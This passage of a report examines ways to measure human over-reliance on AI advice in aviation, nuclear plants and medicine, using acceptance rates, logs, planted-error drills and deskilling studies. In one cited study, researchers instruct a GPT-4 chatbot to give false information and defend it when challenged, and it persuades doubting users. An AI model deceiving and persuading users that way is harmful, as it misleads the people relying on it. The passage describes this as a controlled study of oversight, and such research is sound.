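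The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that works with them as a team. Existing certification rules for large aircraft have more force. In both Europe and the United States, they require cockpit equipment to let a trained crew do its tasks safely and, as far as practicable, manage the errors that can reasonably be expected when using it. Following wrong advice could be one of those errors, so an authority could ask for evidence from tests that plant errors in the advice. However, the rules cover only installed equipment, so they would not apply to a chat assistant on a pilot's own tablet or to SMART, which runs on the ground.

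The NRC's guidance for reviewing control-room designs comes closest to calling for a test for over-reliance. It calls for crews to work through realistic simulator scenarios, including equipment failures, while evaluators measure plant performance, crew performance, situation awareness and workload. A plant could add wrong AI advice to these scenarios with little change to the method. If all the advice in the test is right, though, a design could pass even if its operators never check the advice. The guidance covers control rooms, so a plant following it would not normally test engineers who use NIVA at their desks.

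The ECA and IFALPA want AI to support pilots without replacing them, and people to keep full control and accountability. Their priorities include transparent systems, training that preserves core pilot skills, and calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable a system is. The summary of their position does not include a method for measuring calibrated trust.

Pilots' skills also matter for measurement, because over-reliance depends on what the pilot could have done alone. Suppose pilots follow the same 20 wrong recommendations before and after several years with an assistant. At first they could have solved 16 of those cases alone, and later only 8. Measured over-reliance would halve, even though the pilots were making just as many mistakes and had become worse at flying without help. A regulator that asks for a reliance score should therefore also ask how well pilots perform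 with the assistant switched off.

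## Detecting over-reliance in live operations

An airline or plant can choose to measure over-reliance in live operations, but unlike in a simulator, it rarely knows which advice was wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 50 per shift. She will receive a wrong one about once every 20 shifts, and there is a 37% chance that she will go 20 shifts without any. Even when she receives one, she and her employer may never find out that it was wrong.

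### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Most tools can record how often users accept their advice. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who follows all of them accepts 100%, while one who rejects only the wrong ones accepts 99.9%. The acceptance rate therefore barely distinguishes the two.

Acceptance rates are hard to interpret even when operators reject some recommendations. Suppose two operators each receive 10,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each rejects 100. Both have an acceptance rate of 99%, but the first operator's rejections might include all ten wrong recommendations and the second's might include none.

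To distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance, someone has to check later whether the advice was right. This is easy for a forecast of tank pressure, which an engineer can compare with the actual reading an hour later. A recommended inspection interval might take years to prove wrong. Experts could instead review past recommendations, but if 1 in 1,000 is wrong, they would have to check about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding an error. Reviewing only the cases that ended badly is quicker, but it misses the errors that operators caught and those that did no harm.

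A low acceptance rate is also a poor target. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA that cites an analysis of 106 experiments. When AI alone did better than people alone, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in AI companies, but the warning applies to any tool that is more accurate than its users. If a manager presses users to reject more of the tool's advice, they may mostly reject good advice.

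### Comparing records with and without the tool

An investigator does not need to score each piece of AI advice to test whether it changes what people do. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. PreA then sends the specialist a report with the patient's history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The study randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone were 29% shorter than those with patients who had not used it.

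To find out whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers took 576 clinical notes on patients who had used PreA and 300 on patients who had not. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the rest. They measured its success with the F1 score:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The classifier had an F1 of 0.57 and a precision of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of notes labelled PreA that really were, and recall, the share of PreA notes that the classifier found. Because 66% of the notes were PreA, labelling each note by coin toss would give a precision of about 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, which also gives an F1 of 0.57. The classifier therefore did no better than chance on F1.

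This counts against widespread changes in how doctors wrote their notes, such as pasting in the chatbot's phrases. Tao and colleagues call it compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But they had shown the reports only on the patient's phone, to prevent copying, so an absence of copied text is unsurprising.

The result does not rule out over-reliance. If a doctor wrongly accepts a suggestion of pneumonia, her note will look like any other note about pneumonia. If doctors had followed a wrong suggestion in 2% of cases, about 12 of the 576 notes would be affected, spread across as many as 24 specialties, and the classifier would have been unlikely to detect them. The researchers also found no significant difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments the doctors recorded, but replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one would not change those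 numbers.

Other results suggest that the reports did influence some doctors. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those particularly valued its suggested diagnoses. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's at least 92% of the time, but more than a quarter of the notes had no diagnosis. The high agreement could mean that doctors deferred to the chatbot, or that both were usually right.

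A stronger test would have every patient use the chatbot but withhold a random half of the reports from the doctors. If doctors' diagnoses agreed with 80% of the withheld reports and 92% of the ones they saw, seeing the reports would account for the extra 12 percentage points. Experts who did not know which reports the doctors had seen could then judge whether seeing them made the diagnoses better or worse. A plant could do much the same before launching a diagnostic tool by running it for a few months without showing operators its output. This would also show how operators perform without the tool, which is much harder to measure once everyone uses it.

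### Signs of over-reliance in usage logs

Another approach is to look for behaviour that tends to go with over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 people recruited from two universities (average age 22). They ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. They used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give false information, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend it if challenged.

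A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance by how much of the false information ended up in the final answer. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They then looked for sequences of actions typical of people with high or low over-reliance scores.

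| Behaviour | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Starting the task (summary and trip) | No typical pattern | Scrolled through the task first |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
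| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, then asked the chatbot a follow-up question | No typical pattern |

The last row matters most for control rooms, although it comes from only nine participants. They seem to have doubted the chatbot's answer and then asked the chatbot about it. One wrote that after discussing the disagreement with the chatbot, "it convinced me". A supervisor who counted follow-up questions as checks would have taken them for careful users. A useful log therefore has to distinguish questions to the model from independent checks, such as opening a manual or a display.

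It is unknown how accurately these signs would identify over-reliance. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. They also scored each participant only once per task, so a burst of pasting that they linked to high over-reliance may not have included any false information. They acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. Because the chatbot gave false information in every task, the study cannot show how people behave when the advice is right.

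Even a good detector would be hard to use when errors are rare. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of the sessions in which an operator follows wrong advice and 10% of all other sessions. If she follows wrong advice in one session in 1,000, then 10,000 sessions contain ten real cases. The alarm flags eight of them, along with 999 sessions in which she did not follow wrong advice, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

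Logs are more useful for describing how a whole group works. A plant could use them to find out how often its engineers open the documents NIVA cites, and whether they do so less after six months. A decline would show that engineers are checking less, but not how many errors get through as a result.

### Planting errors in live work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose running reliance drills during ordinary work. In a drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's advice and sees whether the user notices. Because the organisation planted the mistake, it knows exactly which advice is wrong. The researchers compare the drills to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff.

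Hunter and colleagues' main example of a drill is hypothetical. Doctors use an AI system to draft replies to patients' emails, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the email system blocks it and tells her about the mistake. The researchers have not tested drills in practice, but they outline an experiment with about 150 medical students.

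An organisation would need many drills to show that over-reliance is rare. If operators would follow a proportion p of such errors, the chance that they follow none of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is about:

**p = 3 ÷ n**

If operators follow none of n planted errors, the true rate at which they follow such errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. The last column below assumes 50 recommendations per shift and one planted error per 1,000 recommendations.

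| Planted errors, none followed | True rate is below about | Operator shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 600 |
| 60 | 5% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |

Forty operators working 30 shifts each could encounter 60 planted errors between them, but each operator would see only one or two. The result would describe the group but would be a poor measure of any one operator, who would need five or six years to encounter 60. If the group followed three of the 60 errors, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%.

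The 3/n limit also holds only for errors that are as hard to spot as the planted ones. Airport security shows how hard it is to make planted tests realistic. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' baggage. This is a routine use of planted tests in live safety work, though it tests whether screeners find threats rather than whether they resist wrong advice. Screeners get feedback on their performance, and under European rules, many airports send those who detect too few of the images for extra training and a test they must pass before they resume screening.

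Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or because no attacker would pack a weapon that way (for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse). They rated 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

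Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A planted LLM error could also be too easy to spot, for example if it names a pump that the plant does not have. Recorded failures, such as the models' cowl-flap error, would be more realistic.

Regular tests also change the behaviour they measure. People detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and airports project false ones partly to counteract this. The 88% therefore comes from screeners who expect to see a weapon, usually a false one, from time to time. Operators who know about drills may likewise check more carefully. That is a benefit while the drills continue, but the results would probably understate over-reliance at a plant without drills.

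Drills that plant errors in AI advice might lead operators to reject anything that looks slightly odd, especially if they get into trouble for following a planted error but not for refusing good advice. An organisation should therefore record how often operators reject unaltered advice before and after the drills begin. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people after each drill to discourage this overcorrection. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors.

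### Stopping a planted error before it does harm

A live drill is safest when software can stop a decision before it takes effect, as in the email example. Advice about a maintenance schedule, or a SMART recommendation for traffic several hours ahead, also leaves time to intervene. But a controller who follows a planted error may radio a pilot immediately, and software can't take back the instruction. Drills for work like this belong in a simulator. Hunter and colleagues also favor simulators for nuclear command and control, where they consider live drills always too dangerous.

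To remove a planted error, the investigator has to block any action based on it, give the operator the correct advice at once, tell any colleague who has heard the wrong advice, and mark the error as planted in the log. With an LLM, the investigator should also delete the error from the conversation, since the model's later answers might build on it.

Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. This is sensible, but the results would then leave out emergencies, when people have the least time to check the AI's advice. Simulator tests would have to cover those cases.

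Operators can consent to drills in general without knowing when one will happen. They should also know who will see their results and what happens if they fail. Hunter and colleagues propose starting with a warning and moving on to training if the problem continues. Punishing someone for a single failure would make little sense, because an operator who follows only 5% of planted errors will fail one drill in 20. A failure doesn't prove over-reliance, so the organisation should also give the same case to similar operators without the AI advice to see whether they make the same error.

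### Performance when the tool is off

An operator may miss planted errors because she has lost the skill to recognise them. Testing her without the tool can reveal this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

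In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, doctors performed colonoscopies with or without the software depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software.

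| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

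Comparing work with and without a tool can be misleading if using the tool has made operators worse at working without it. In the later period, doctors did 2.9 points better with AI than without it, but still 3.1 points worse than before the AI arrived. An investigator who looked only at the later period would see a benefit, when the AI might just be making up for part of a loss it had caused.

But the third row also gives a reason to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues report that this software raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier randomised trial. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen from 28.4% to about 34%. It was 25.3%, much closer to the 27% expected from a starting point of 22.4%. Something seems to have lowered detection on days with AI as well, and a change in patients or working conditions would explain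 that at least as easily as a loss of skill.

The patients and the workload may both have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), argues that the extra workload might explain the fall in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also doubts that the adjustments removed every difference between the two groups of patients.

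Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Sánchez adds that the season could have contributed. The study is a reason to look for lost skill in other kinds of work, but it does not establish that AI caused any loss of skill.

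A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio for the period after AI compared with the period before was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69) therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

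Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably developed a habit of looking less carefully, rather than lost the ability to find adenomas.

A health service could separate the effect of AI from changes in patients or workload by introducing the software at half of its centres six months before the rest. If detection without AI fell only at the centres that started first, the software would be a much more likely cause.

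### Why lost skill is harder to correct

A doctor who misses an adenoma while using AI has over-relied on it if she could have found the adenoma herself but left the search to the software. If she could no longer find it however carefully she looked, she has lost a skill. A miss on a day without AI is not over-reliance, because she had no advice to rely on.

Reminders to check can reduce over-reliance but do little to restore lost skill. Suppose an operator examines half of her tool's recommendations and spots 80% of the errors in those, so she catches 40% of all errors. A reminder that gets her to examine every recommendation would raise that to 80%. If her skill has faded and she spots only 40% of the errors in the recommendations she examines, the same reminder raises the share she catches from 20% to 40%. She also has less reason to follow it, because each check takes as long as before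 but is half as likely to catch an error.

When operators lose skill, the tool can also look better than it is, because they recognise fewer of its errors. They need practice without the tool. A plant could test operators on a standard set of simulated faults, without AI, before it introduces an assistant and every year afterwards. If it skips the first test, it cannot later tell whether an operator has lost a skill or never had it.

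### What aviation's existing monitoring could add

Airlines already have three ways of studying routine flights that they could adapt to AI advice. In flight-data monitoring, analysts search recordings from ordinary flights for signs of trouble, such as an approach that was too fast. If an assistant logged each answer and its exact time, analysts could look for wrong answers that pilots acted on soon afterwards. For example, a pilot might ask about flaps, receive the wrong setting and select it 20 seconds later.

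Without the assistant's log, the flight data would show the flap setting but not the reason for it. The data also would not reveal bad advice if the flight looked normal, such as a recommendation to divert to an airport that is running out of room. A recording of the controls cannot show whether the pilot looked anything up before acting.

A trained observer in the cockpit can see whether pilots check the AI's advice. In line observation, the observer joins a normal flight and notes how the crew deals with problems and mistakes. She could also record whether the pilots open the manual after getting a recommendation, or whether one of them questions it. But if a crew receives ten recommendations per flight and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see a wrong one only about once in 100 flights, and she may not recognise it. Line observation is therefore better suited to measuring how often crews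 check advice, which she can see on every flight. The rate she records may still be too high, since people tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

Incident reports can pick up rare events from thousands of flights at little cost. Their main weakness is that a pilot can report wrong advice only if she finds out it was wrong. Her account may also be unreliable, as with the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator never showed.

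Incident reports cannot give a rate of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They counted a case as over-reliance only if all three models labeled it as one where people had relied on AI without adequate checks. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, but nobody knows how often people relied on AI in the same way without an incident, or how many incidents went unreported. The labels also don't show that the people involved would have done better alone.

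An airline could make its own reports more useful by attaching the assistant's log to each one automatically.
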